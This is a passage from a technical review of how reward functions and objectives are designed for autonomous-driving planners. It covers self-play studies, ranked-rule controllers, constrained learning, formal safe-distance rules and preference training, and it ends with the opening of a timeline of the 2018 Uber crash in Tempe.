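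"Good" here means a high PDMS, so the condition does not guard against faults that PDMS leaves out. *CLOVER*'s consecutive plans were so inconsistent that only 35% passed the extended-comfort check. Ang and colleagues raised this to 75.5% by favouring plans close to those of a second, simpler planner. On the difficult two-stage test, *CLOVER* scored 48.3, the same as DrivoR. Ang and colleagues call the method "closed-loop", but all of the planner's feedback during training comes from scoring plans for recorded scenes, and it never drives.

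Even where gains carry over, they have mostly been in staying on the road rather than avoiding collisions. In World Engine with the controller, the score for staying on the road rose by 0.07 to 0.25 for the five planners, while their collision scores changed by between −0.02 and +0.03. Plan-R1 shows the same pattern in closed-loop nuPlan tests. Reinforcement learning raised its overall score from 0.855 to 0.889 in replayed traffic and from 0.810 to 0.877 in traffic that reacts to the car, but at-fault collisions showed no reliable change in either.

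The planners whose gains carried over best all constrain their plans in some way. NoRD and ZTRS can only choose from trajectories that come from human driving, Plan-R1 builds its plans from a fixed set of 1,024 pieces, and TOAD penalises plans that stray from an anchor. This may keep a planner from finding strange, jerky plans that score well only with one controller. A reward for staying near the human path doesn't seem to be enough, since Qwen-Drive had one and still had the largest reversal. Zhu and colleagues regard NoRD's fixed trajectories and TOAD's penalties as possible but untested explanations. A test would train the same planner with and without the restriction and compare how each version drives.

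## Self-play driving: many reward terms or few, 2025 to 2026

The planners trained on NAVSIM's score learned from recorded scenes, in which other traffic doesn't react. In self-play, copies of one network drive all the cars in a simulated town, and the network learns from what happens to each car. The reward function has to supply everything the network could otherwise have learned from recordings of human driving, including which side of the road to drive on.

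Researchers disagree about how many terms the reward for self-play driving needs. Apple's Gigaflow adds up ten terms with random weights, and its cars averaged 3 million simulated km between incidents. A smaller attempt in Estonia scored far lower, and its car sometimes drove around a red light through the oncoming lane. A group in Tübingen argues for rewarding only progress along the route and reducing that reward when the car drives badly.

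### Gigaflow's ten terms

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The simulator has no camera images, which makes it fast enough to cover 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one eight-GPU machine. Each road user has a destination, up to three waypoints, and its own reward weights. The table gives the six terms that matter most here, with speed in m/s.

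| Event | Points | Weight α in training | Weight α in the long test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 | – | – |
| Collision | −(α + 0.1 × speed) | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Leaving the road | −α | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Crossing the stop line at a red light | −α | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Acceleration above 3 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³ | −α per step for each limit exceeded | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Driving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s | +α per second | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

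The other four terms reward the car for following the lane direction and staying near the lane centre, and penalise reversing and time spent moving. The speed reward is so small that a car needs 400 seconds of driving to earn as much as it gets for one waypoint, and it doesn't grow at speeds above 2.5 m/s. Its main use is to speed up early training and prevent gridlock.

The time penalty stops when the car is stationary, so waiting isn't penalized directly. But training discounts later rewards by 0.1% per 0.3-second step, so a 10-second wait reduces the value of every later waypoint by about 3%, and a two-minute wait reduces it by 33%. A car with four waypoints close ahead would lose about 1.3 points by waiting two minutes, more than the largest penalty for running the light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoided this by limiting red lights in training to 10 seconds. They report that the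 cars still wait at longer lights in other simulators.

The crash penalty is low by the standards of Knox and colleagues' audit. Even at the highest weight, a car loses only 4 points for a collision at 10 m/s, so one that crashed once for every five waypoints it reached would outscore a parked car. The trained cars crash far less often than that. Even a low penalty favours avoiding a crash when the car loses almost no progress by doing so, which is usually the case in this simulator because nothing blocks a car's view of nearby road users. The size of the penalty would matter more where a hedge hides the road and the car has to slow down to be safe.

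### One network, many driving styles

Gigaflow draws new weights for every road user at the start of each drive and gives them to the network as an input. Training then looks for one policy π that does well on average over all the weights α:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R_\alpha(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid o_t,\alpha)$$

Here o is what the car observes, γ is the discount factor and R_α is the reward with weights α. Because the network receives the weights, it can learn to stop at a red light when the penalty is 1 and to drive through when the penalty is close to 0. An engineer can then change the driving style without retraining by entering different weights. A low comfort weight, for example, makes the car turn more sharply.

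Road users can't see each other's reward weights, so each must cope with others that may run red lights or drive against the traffic. The simulator also makes up to 5% of road users occasionally blind to other vehicles and makes up to 10% brake sharply at random.

Someone still has to choose the reward weights for a real car. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) argue in *CaRL* that conditioning only postpones this tuning until after training, and may need more data because the network has to learn many policies. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest choosing the weights that bring the car closest to an ideal recorded driver. That would make prediction error the objective again, though only for setting about a dozen numbers rather than training a whole network.

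Cautious reward weights aren't a safe default either. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network and tested it among rule-based traffic with aggressive, normal and cautious weights. The aggressive version crashed most often, but the cautious one crashed slightly more often than the normal one. The researchers suggest that hesitating in dense traffic can itself cause dangerous situations.

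### Three million kilometres among copies

The 3 million km figure comes from a separate test in which 50 copies of the network drove among one another, all using the cautious weights in the table. Any collision or road departure counted as an incident. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States.

The test was much easier than real traffic. Every driver was careful and reacted in the same way. The researchers removed the random errors in the cars' motion, made each car see the others as slightly larger than they were, and used regular traffic lights. Every road user was at least 2 m long and 1.5 m wide, so there were no pedestrians. In this test, the network almost never made a mistake among copies of itself, but the result can't be compared with human crash rates.

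Tests in other simulators are better evidence. On nuPlan, with traffic that reacts to the car, Gigaflow scored 93.8, against 92.1 for PDM-Hybrid. In 44,097 short scenes based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them all and judged five to be avoidable and the car's fault. In most of the others, simulated traffic swerved into the car or the scene began with a collision.

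### A smaller version in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar system for eventual use on the roads of Tartu, Estonia. They used the open simulator PufferDrive and a detailed map with 436 km of lanes. They trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The table gives average driving scores on three sets of routes in CARLA.

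| Routes | Deep Sets network | Transformer network | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

This was not an exact replication, since Gigaflow had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps and the Tartu networks had never driven on those maps. The Transformer's collision rates with vehicles and pedestrians were broadly similar to Gigaflow's on these routes. Its low scores came mostly from taking wrong turns, getting stuck, and breaking rules at lights and stop signs. But on the Waymo scenes, the Transformer collided in 2.2% of cases, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow.

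The reward has nearly the same terms as Gigaflow's. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25 points, and moving along the road at 2.5 m/s or more earns 0.0025 points per second. The comfort term subtracts up to 0.01 points for every tenth of a second in which forward or sideways acceleration exceeds 3 m/s². A collision subtracts C(1 + 0.1v) points, where C is a random weight between 0 and 1.

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s has to brake at 4 m/s², the hardest braking the network can request. Stopping takes 3.75 s and loses the car at most 0.375 points, while a collision at full speed loses it 2.5C. Braking is clearly better when C = 1, but driving into the obstacle scores higher when C is below 0.15 and the full comfort penalty applies. Training deliberately includes drivers with these settings so that the others learn to cope with them.

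The weights changed how the cars drove. In the last part of training, 49% of collisions involved at least one vehicle with a collision weight below 0.1, compared with about 19% expected from random pairing. But raising the weight on leaving the road above 0.25 made no further difference to how often cars left it.

### Around the red light

For the CARLA tests, Sisask and colleagues set the reward weights to their maximum, including the penalty for running red lights. The Transformer still committed many red-light violations, and the researchers watched 110 of them.

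About 84% of the violations seem to have come from cars that followed the red-light rule they learned in training but broke CARLA's broader one. In training, a car lost points if any part of it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but isn't fully inside the junction when the light turns red.

In the other 16%, or about 18 cases, the car exploited the reward. The stop line covered only the lane leading into the junction, so the car used the oncoming lane to drive around the line and through the red light without a penalty. A higher penalty wouldn't have prevented this, because the car never touched the line, and would have given it more reason to take the detour. Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction on red. They can't explain why Gigaflow rarely ran red lights with what seems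 to be a very similar rule.

Stop signs were a different problem, because the reward didn't cover them. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers treated both as yield signs and set no penalty for crossing the line. The car therefore wasn't exploiting a loophole when it violated a stop sign. Of the 117 stop-sign violations the researchers watched, 62% happened when the car had no one to give way to. In 24%, the car gave way but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

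Self-play produced some cooperation without specific rewards for it, but the cars didn't reliably follow the traffic code. In 63 tests with one car on a main road and another on a side road, there were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the yield lines from the network changed the outcome in only one test. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39% of tests. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car stopped in 14%, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%.

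Two copies of the network can safely follow any convention they share, but a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained to maximise a reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people. Sisask and colleagues haven't found a general way to compute whether a car gave way correctly, so they suggest adding some human driving data for behaviour like this. They cite *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) as a demonstration.

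### CaRL: only progress earns points

Jaeger and colleagues blame sums of many terms for some of the failures in reinforcement learning for driving. Their planner, CaRL, doesn't use self-play. It learns to drive one car among the simulator's own traffic, with the reward

$$r_t=\text{RC}_t\prod_i p_{t,i}-T$$

RC is the percentage of the route completed in that step, each p is a factor between 0 and 1, and T is a final penalty. A collision, a road departure, a missed red light or stop sign, a wrong turn, or 90 seconds without moving ends the drive. T is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 otherwise. Smaller faults reduce the points for progress:

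- **Speeding:** the factor falls from 1 to 0 as the car goes from the speed limit to 8 km/h above it.
- **Lane position:** the factor falls from 1 at the lane centre to 0 at the marking, except in junctions.
- **Time-to-collision:** the factor is 0.5 after a violation.
- **Comfort:** the factor falls by a twelfth for each of six limits that the car exceeds, to no less than 0.5.

In CARLA, the last two factors apply for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. Hard braking reduces the car's reward for future progress, but a crash removes all of it, so a comfort violation can't be penalized more than a crash at the same moment, as it could be with additive comfort penalties.

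The reward still fails the audit's check on preference order. A car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that a beginner wouldn't lose points for starting to drive, the justification that Knox and colleagues rejected. A crash also loses the car fewer points near the end of the route, when it has little progress left to earn.

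A related problem appeared in nuPlan, where each scene lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early. The planner drove aggressively for short-term progress, at the expense of avoiding collisions. The researchers therefore gave 60 of the 100 available points for surviving to the end of the scene. With this bonus, staying parked scores 60, which is rightly more than the score of about 50 for crashing halfway.

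The researchers compared their reward with that of Roach, an earlier planner, by training the same network in CARLA with each. Roach's reward adds up terms for how well the car matches a target speed, position and heading computed by hand-written rules. The researchers also varied the batch size, the number of simulated steps averaged in each update of the network. The table gives the mean driving score and standard deviation over five training runs.

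| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The difference is small when each reward is used with its better batch size. But CaRL's reward keeps working with larger batches, which let developers train on many more simulators in parallel. With further changes, 300 million training steps and a batch size of 16,384, the score reached 64. A rule-based planner with extra information about the test scenarios scored 73.

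Some cars trained with Roach's reward also learned to wait at green lights. The reward gives a car points for standing still at a red light, because the target speed there is zero. CARLA's lights are red for much longer than they are green, so a car could easily gain points by waiting through the green light until the next red. In most training runs, the cars eventually stopped doing this, but the final cars still slowed down as they approached green lights.

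These results are good evidence against Roach's reward but weaker evidence against adding terms in general. Gigaflow adds up ten terms and trains with a batch of 256,000. A stationary car earns almost nothing under Gigaflow's reward but can earn a lot under Roach's. The number of terms may matter less than whether a car can earn reward without driving.

Another of Jaeger's experiments fits this explanation. It replaced the factors for comfort, speed and time-to-collision with a weighted sum like nuPlan's, and doubled the training data. In reactive traffic, the nuPlan score rose from 90.6 to 93.1 and comfort rose from 89 to 97, while the collision score stayed at 97.1. In CARLA, the same kind of reward made driving worse, because a stationary car gets full marks for all three added terms. In nuPlan, cars start at the human driver's speed, so they can't avoid driving.

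### Matched networks, different rewards

Distelzweig and colleagues compared simple and complex rewards within self-play. They trained two networks of the same design for 100 billion steps each. The simple reward covers only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. The complex one adds terms for comfort, lane position, lane direction, speed, reversing and time, with the same weights as in Gigaflow's long test. Neither network received the reward weights as an input.

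The simple-reward and complex-reward networks were both tested in 1,000 Waymo scenes with a lot of interaction between vehicles. Each had a low rate of at-fault collisions when copies of itself drove the other cars. When the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model drove them instead, the simple-reward network's rate was about ten times as high and didn't steadily improve with more training. The gap was even larger for the complex-reward network.

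The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of terms, because the collision weight also differed, at 0.5 in the simple reward and 3 in the complex one. By the published formula, the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is 1.5 points in the simple reward and 4 in the complex one. Even with the extra terms and the higher penalty, the network overfit to the traffic it had trained with. Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's random weights with reducing this problem by exposing the network to many kinds of driver, though this requires far more training.

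A "simple" reward also means different things in the two studies. On nuPlan with reactive traffic, a self-play network trained with the three-term reward scored 39 for comfort and 67 overall, while CaRL scored 89 and 91. The two systems differ in more than their rewards, but CaRL's reward does take comfort into account. It has a single source of points, which it reduces for discomfort, speeding and poor lane position.

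## Alternatives to fixed weights: ranked rules, hard limits and human ratings

Every objective discussed so far sets how much safety can be traded for progress, either through a weight a designer chose or through the way the terms multiply. Some researchers try to avoid setting this trade-off by ranking the goals in order of importance, setting a hard limit on danger, or training on people's judgements of whole plans. These methods remove the weights, but the balance between safety and progress then depends in large part on thresholds, risk estimates and assumptions about other drivers.

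### What a weighted sum cannot choose

Suppose a developer can choose among three planners, each scored from 0 to 1 for safety and for progress. Planner A keeps the car parked and scores (1, 0). Planner B drives as fast as it can and scores (0, 1). Planner C scores (0.45, 0.45). With weight w on safety and 1 − w on progress, the totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so C never has the highest total.

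C is still a reasonable choice, because neither A nor B beats it on both measures. An option is on the Pareto front if no other option is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. All three planners are on the front, but C's scores lie below the straight line between A and B, so no weighted sum can select it. If C scored 0.55 on both measures, it would win for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

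C is worth having even though its scores of 0.45 can be beaten on average. Tossing a coin before each trip to choose between A and B would average 0.5 on both measures, but half the trips would be as dangerous as possible. Multiplying the two scores selects C, which gets 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20, while A and B get 0. The gates in PDMS have a similar effect.

In *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, Elayan and Kontar (2026) looked for the Pareto front in recordings of partly automated cars at four junctions and on a motorway in Washington, D.C. They scored each moment for safety, efficiency and "interaction", which they calculated from jerk and braking. Only 43 moments, or 0.23%, were on the front. The method compares moments from different traffic conditions, so a car on an empty road can outscore one in a queue on every measure without driving any better. The low percentage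 therefore doesn't mean that the cars drove badly the rest of the time.

### EvaDrive keeps the scores apart

Jiao, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *EvaDrive* that adding up scores for safety, comfort and efficiency hides the trade-offs between them, a problem they call "scalarization bias". Their planner proposes 64 trajectories, and a second network predicts a separate score for each goal. The program keeps the trajectories on the Pareto front, about eight or nine on average, and uses a sample of them to guide another round of proposals.

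On NAVSIM, a planner trained on a single summed reward reached a PDMS of 91.7, compared with 93.5 with separate scores and 94.9 for the full EvaDrive method. These results are weaker evidence for separate scores than they appear, because another table in the paper gives 91.7 for a version that already has separate scores. TrajHF, which learns from a single reward based on human preferences, scored 94.0 in the same comparison. EvaDrive also still combines its separate scores in a weighted sum at each training update.

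In one experiment, the network learned the weights itself. According to Jiao and colleagues, it favoured terms that were easy to improve, such as comfort and progress, and neglected safety terms that required complex changes to the trajectory. This is the paper's best evidence that training can put other objectives ahead of safety.

| Weights | Collision avoidance | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
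| Learned by the network | 89.3 | 76.5 | 87.2 |
| Conservative | 99.1 | 87.2 | 93.5 |
| Equal | 98.9 | 91.9 | 94.2 |
| Aggressive | 98.7 | 93.3 | 94.9 |

Progress and comfort also got worse in the end. The result is a good reason not to let training choose the weights, but it is little evidence against fixed weights, which all did much better. Among the fixed settings, the one with the most collisions had the highest PDMS.

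### Ranked rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that nuTonomy used on its self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules in order of priority, and each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. In the simplest case, with one rule at each rank, the program compares two plans on the highest rule and moves to the next only if they tie, so comfort counts only between plans that are equally safe.

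Ranking impact speed above comfort fixes the emergency-braking problem in hand-written cost functions, where a large enough weight on comfort made hitting an obstacle without braking the best-scoring option. With the ranking, the car stops whenever it can, and comfort only affects how it stops.

Exact ties are rare, though. If the safety rule measures the gap to a cyclist, a plan that leaves 1.501 m beats one that leaves 1.500 m, even if its ride is much rougher. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, say 1.5 m, at or above which the violation is zero. Every plan that meets the threshold then counts as equally safe.

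Strict ranking can also keep the car from moving at all. Any driving carries some risk of a crash, so if the top rule is to minimise risk, the ranking selects planner A, the parked car, regardless of the lower rules. Thresholds help, but a rule about lane markings that ranks above progress would still keep the car behind a broken-down van until the van is moved, whereas a human driver would check for oncoming traffic and cross the line.

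### A ranking made of very unequal weights

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, built a controller that approximates a ranking. It plans three seconds ahead, ten times a second. Strict ranking would mean solving several optimisation problems in order at every step, which takes longer. The researchers instead sorted the rules into four tiers (safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency) and penalised violations with very different weights:

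$$J_{\text{slack}}=\sum_{j=1}^{4}\rho_j\sum_k\big(s_k^{(j)}\big)^2,\qquad \rho=(10^8,\,10^5,\,10^2,\,1)$$

Here s is the size of the largest violation in tier j at step k. Braking 1 m/s² harder than the comfort limit adds a penalty of 10² × 1² = 100, the same as going 1 mm past the limit at the road's edge (10⁸ × 0.001²). Even the collision limit is enforced only by a very large penalty, so a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a small violation in a higher one. This makes freezing less likely, but the controller can't guarantee the ranking.

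The researchers tested the controller in 150 simulated scenes based on Waymo's recordings, with traffic that reacts to the car. They checked whether it followed 25 rules. Sixteen cover safety and traffic regulations, seven mostly cover smoothness, and two measure how closely the car follows the recorded human. The table gives the average share of time without a violation.

| Driver | Safety and traffic rules | Matching the recording |
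|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human drive | 93.7% | 100% |
| Ranked-rule controller | 93.6% | 89.9% |
| Path-following with the Intelligent Driver Model | 91.8% | 33.0% |
| Planner modelled on PDM-Closed | 91.5% | 67.9% |

Giving all four tiers the same weight increased the controller's shortfall against the human on the 16 rules from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising every weight to 10⁸ increased it to 1.03 points, which suggests that the order of the weights matters more than their size. However, the differences are small, and the 95% interval for the original version runs from 1.07 points worse than the human to 0.52 points better.

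### Good driving and driving like the recording

Hajieghrary and colleagues argue that benchmarks should score the two kinds of rule separately. A car that drives as well as the human, but in a different lane, loses marks only on a rule about matching the recording. A replay of the human's drive gets full marks on such a rule even if the human drove badly.

The choice of rules can change whether the controller scores better or worse than the human driver. On the average of all 25 rules, the controller did worse than the human in 44 scenes and better in 32. On the 16 safety and traffic rules, it did worse in 30 and better in 34. The researchers would add progress along the mapped route to the safety score, since otherwise a parked car would score very well. They think nuPlan's closed-loop score avoids the problem, although its progress term also compares the car with the human driver.

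Their own safety score has a different weakness. It is a plain average, so a longer following gap can offset leaving the road. The controller complied less often than the human with the rule against crossing the road edge (by 2.9 points), the speed limit (2.3) and the rule to stay on the drivable surface (2.1). Longer following gaps (2.6 points better) and more room at the sides (1.9) made up for much of this, which is how a controller that ranks safety first nearly tied with the human. The losses came from the half of the scenes in which the car strayed furthest from the human's path.

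### A ceiling on crashes

A developer can also limit crash risk directly and maximise progress within the limit. In constrained reinforcement learning, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le d$$

where J is the expected return, C is the expected number of crashes per kilometre and d is the ceiling. A common method subtracts λ(C − d) from the return and adjusts the weight λ after each round of training:

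$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(C-d)\big)$$

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The crash penalty λ rises when the car crashes more often than the ceiling d allows, and falls when it crashes less often. To require the car to be as safe as the sober teenager in the audit by Knox and colleagues, the developer would set d to one crash per 75,000 km, and training would adjust the penalty to match.

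A limit can allow choices that a weighted sum rules out. If safety has to be at least 0.4, planner C makes the most progress of the planners that qualify. But the λ method may not find it, because for any λ the training still maximises a weighted sum. With only these three planners, training would favour B when λ is below 1 and A when λ is above 1, and λ would hover around 1. Average safety could then meet the limit without training settling on C. The problem may be milder in practice, because a network can usually vary its driving more gradually than by switching between three planners.

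Estimating C is harder. To be 95% confident that a car crashes less than once per 75,000 km, a developer needs about 225,000 km without a crash, and the estimate applies only to the version of the model that drove them. A fast simulator such as Gigaflow's can supply that distance, but the ceiling then limits crashes in simulation, where road users may behave differently from real ones.

*Beyond Policy Support* limits something that developers can estimate from recordings. Suppose the human waited at a junction while a van passed at full speed. A plan to pull out looks normal by itself, since drivers pull out all the time, but not in combination with a van that doesn't slow down. The method measures this mismatch as

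$$\Delta_I=\log\frac{p(\text{traffic}\mid\text{human's drive})}{p(\text{traffic}\mid\text{planned drive})}$$

and trains the planner to keep it small. Its authors tested the planner in nuPlan and on a real truck. The limit helps because predicted returns are unreliable for situations that the data doesn't cover. It doesn't cap crash risk, since an unusual combination can be safe and a common one can be dangerous.

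### Safe distances from worst-case rules

Formal safety rules need no estimate of crash probability. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, as a minimum standard for every self-driving car. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

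$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a during its reaction time ρ and then brakes at only b_min. If both cars travel at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the gap has to be at least 28 m.

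*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that cars that obey RSS don't collide in the lengthwise direction. It also generates code from its model in a way that preserves the proof. This is much stronger evidence than any number of test drives, but it depends on the formula's assumptions. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the rear car needs about 42 m, not 28 m. On the packed snow in the earlier example, the tyres could supply only 2.9 m/s² of braking, less than the 4 m/s² the rule assumes.

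More cautious assumptions lengthen the gaps until the car can hardly merge in heavy traffic. Assuming that the car can always brake at 6 m/s² shortens the 28 m gap to 16.5 m. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that there would be no accidents if all cars followed the rules, which human drivers won't always do. It adds that RSS has to separate assertive from aggressive driving, and that where the line falls depends on what a society accepts. Choosing ρ, a and b therefore involves some of the same judgements as choosing weights.

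### Learning from preferences

A developer who can't write down a good exchange rate may still recognise the better of two plans. Preference training uses such comparisons. *DriveDPO*, for example, adjusts the planner with a loss that was first developed for language models:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)}\right)$$

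Here a_w is the preferred plan, a_l is the rejected one, π is the planner's probability for a plan and π_ref is its probability before this stage. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the planner reacts. The loss falls when the preferred plan becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

*DriveDPO* (2025) trains a planner on pairs of plans that are both close to the human trajectory, where the preferred plan is safe and the rejected one is risky. These pairs teach the planner which departures from the human's path are dangerous, which displacement error can't do because it measures only distance from that path. But the pairs are selected automatically, using a safety threshold and distance from the human trajectory, so the planner doesn't learn from people's judgments of the plans.

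TrajHF, described in *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), uses human feedback. It compares groups of sampled plans and keeps an imitation loss so that the planner doesn't lose what it has already learned. Jiao and colleagues object that human rankings are subjective and inconsistent.

Even consistent preferences can produce poor driving if a program turns them into weights. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) give an example in which a simulated user cares equally about a short path and low jerk, with weights of 0.5 each. Two estimates, 0.4/0.6 and 0.6/0.4, are equally close to the true weights. In one scene, the best path has a value of −5.84 to the user, and the estimates lead to paths with values of −5.92 and −6.36. In another scene, the order reverses, and the estimate that did worse in the first scene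 finds the best path.

A small change in the weights can leave the best route unchanged or switch it, for example to the other side of an obstacle. Wilde and Alonso-Mora compared random pairs of weights in a driving simulation and found an average correlation of only 0.45 between how similar the weights were and how good the resulting driving was. They did not test real users, whose answers would add further errors.

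### Human ratings of rare events

Waymo collected human ratings for *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset of 4,021 recorded segments, about 12 hours in total, of situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. Its Rater Feedback Score measures how well a plan matches trajectories that human raters have judged, instead of how far it is from the driver's actual trajectory.

Ratings and displacement error should mostly agree on an empty road, where there is one obvious thing to do, but they can disagree completely when there are two good options. If a driver passed some fallen cargo on the left, a plan that stops well short of the cargo may have an error of many metres and still deserve a high rating. A plan that follows the driver's path but passes half a metre closer to the cargo has a small error and may deserve a low rating.

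Raters can't feel a jolt, and they may not think of a pedestrian hidden behind a van. They also can't see small crash risks. A car that travels at 10 m/s and crashes once every 75,000 km drives about 1.5 million five-second stretches between crashes. Nearly all of them would look fine, as would nearly all the stretches driven by a car that crashes ten times as often. Choosing rare, difficult scenes makes failures easier to find, but the ratings still can't be converted into a crash rate.

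### Letting passengers choose

Passengers disagree about comfort, so some planners let them set part of the objective. The system in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* uses a language model to sort spoken requests into three modes, "fast", "comfort" and "stop", each with its own reward. Compared with comfort mode, fast mode doubles the reward for speed and for keeping a normal following gap, and drops the jerk penalty. Both modes subtract 50 points for a collision.

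Passengers can't change the crash penalty, which is sensible, but 50 points is very little. In fast mode, a car at the speed limit earns 3 points per second for its speed, so it offsets a crash in 17 seconds. In comfort mode, this takes 33 seconds. The reward for "stop" has no collision term. It gives 2 points for standing still and subtracts 50 for failing to brake, regardless of what is behind the car.

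The car had no collisions in 25 simulated runs in fast mode and 25 in comfort mode, on a road with one lane in each direction. The average speeds were almost the same, at 4.5 and 4.4 m/s, but the average time gap to the vehicle ahead was 3.0 s in fast mode and 6.4 s in comfort mode. The language model interpreted 32 of 33 test requests correctly and interpreted the other, a request to stop, as a request for comfort. Passengers must confirm the interpretation before the system acts, which should catch such errors but takes time in an emergency.

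### Several good plans for each scene

*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, November 2026) combines imitation with scored alternatives. Its planner, DriveSTA, still starts from one human drive per scene. It bends and stretches that drive into thousands of smooth variations, simulates each against the recorded traffic and scores it with PDMS. It keeps up to 32 variations that score at least 95, pass every safety and comfort check, and differ from each other by at least 0.25 m on average.

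About 49% of the stored variations scored 100 and 34% scored zero, so plans derived from the same human drive can score anywhere from zero to 100. During training, the program assigns each good variation to a different one of the planner's 64 proposals, which avoids the averaging problem of plain imitation.

The search found good alternatives in 95,998 scenes, and in 55% of those scenes at least one alternative scored higher than the human. The higher-scoring alternatives were not necessarily safer. When the human scored below 95, almost all the lost points were for progress, so a plan that scored higher was usually one that went further.

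With the other training losses unchanged, adding the alternatives raised PDMS from 93.8 to 94.4. Without the alternatives, the best of the 64 proposals already scored 99.3 on average, so most of the room for improvement is in choosing among proposals. The full planner scored 95.1, above the human drivers' 94.8, although Rao and colleagues reported each run's best result on the test set, which slightly inflates the score. In closed-loop driving, the planner scored 44.0 on HUGSIM, compared with 35.7 for DrivoR.

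All the alternatives are variations on what one human did, so they may never include a completely different manoeuvre. The recorded traffic also can't react to them. Because the program scores each plan separately, the training doesn't encourage consecutive plans to agree. When the researchers added 129,409 synthetic scenes to the training data, collision avoidance improved by 4.7 points in the second stage of NAVSIM's difficult two-stage test, but the score for agreement between consecutive plans fell from 70.6 to 32.3.

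## Cases from public roads, 2018 to 2026

Companies rarely publish the objectives they use to train or tune their cars, so outsiders can't check a deployed car's reward function the way Knox and colleagues checked published ones. The best public evidence comes from crash investigations and recall filings, which describe what the software did and sometimes why.

Official documents describe three designs in enough detail to compare them with the research. Uber's test cars delayed and limited emergency braking, and one killed a pedestrian in 2018. Tesla let its cars roll through stop signs. Waymo's cars drove off while school buses were still letting children on or off, because the software prioritized getting out of another vehicle's way. None of these documents mentions a reward for comfort or progress.

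### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driven by Uber's experimental software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents.

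| Time before impact | Speed | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" several times |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | Classified her as a bicycle, soon predicted to stay in the next lane |
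| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Saw an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Predicted a collision, found steering no longer possible and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | Ended the pause, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
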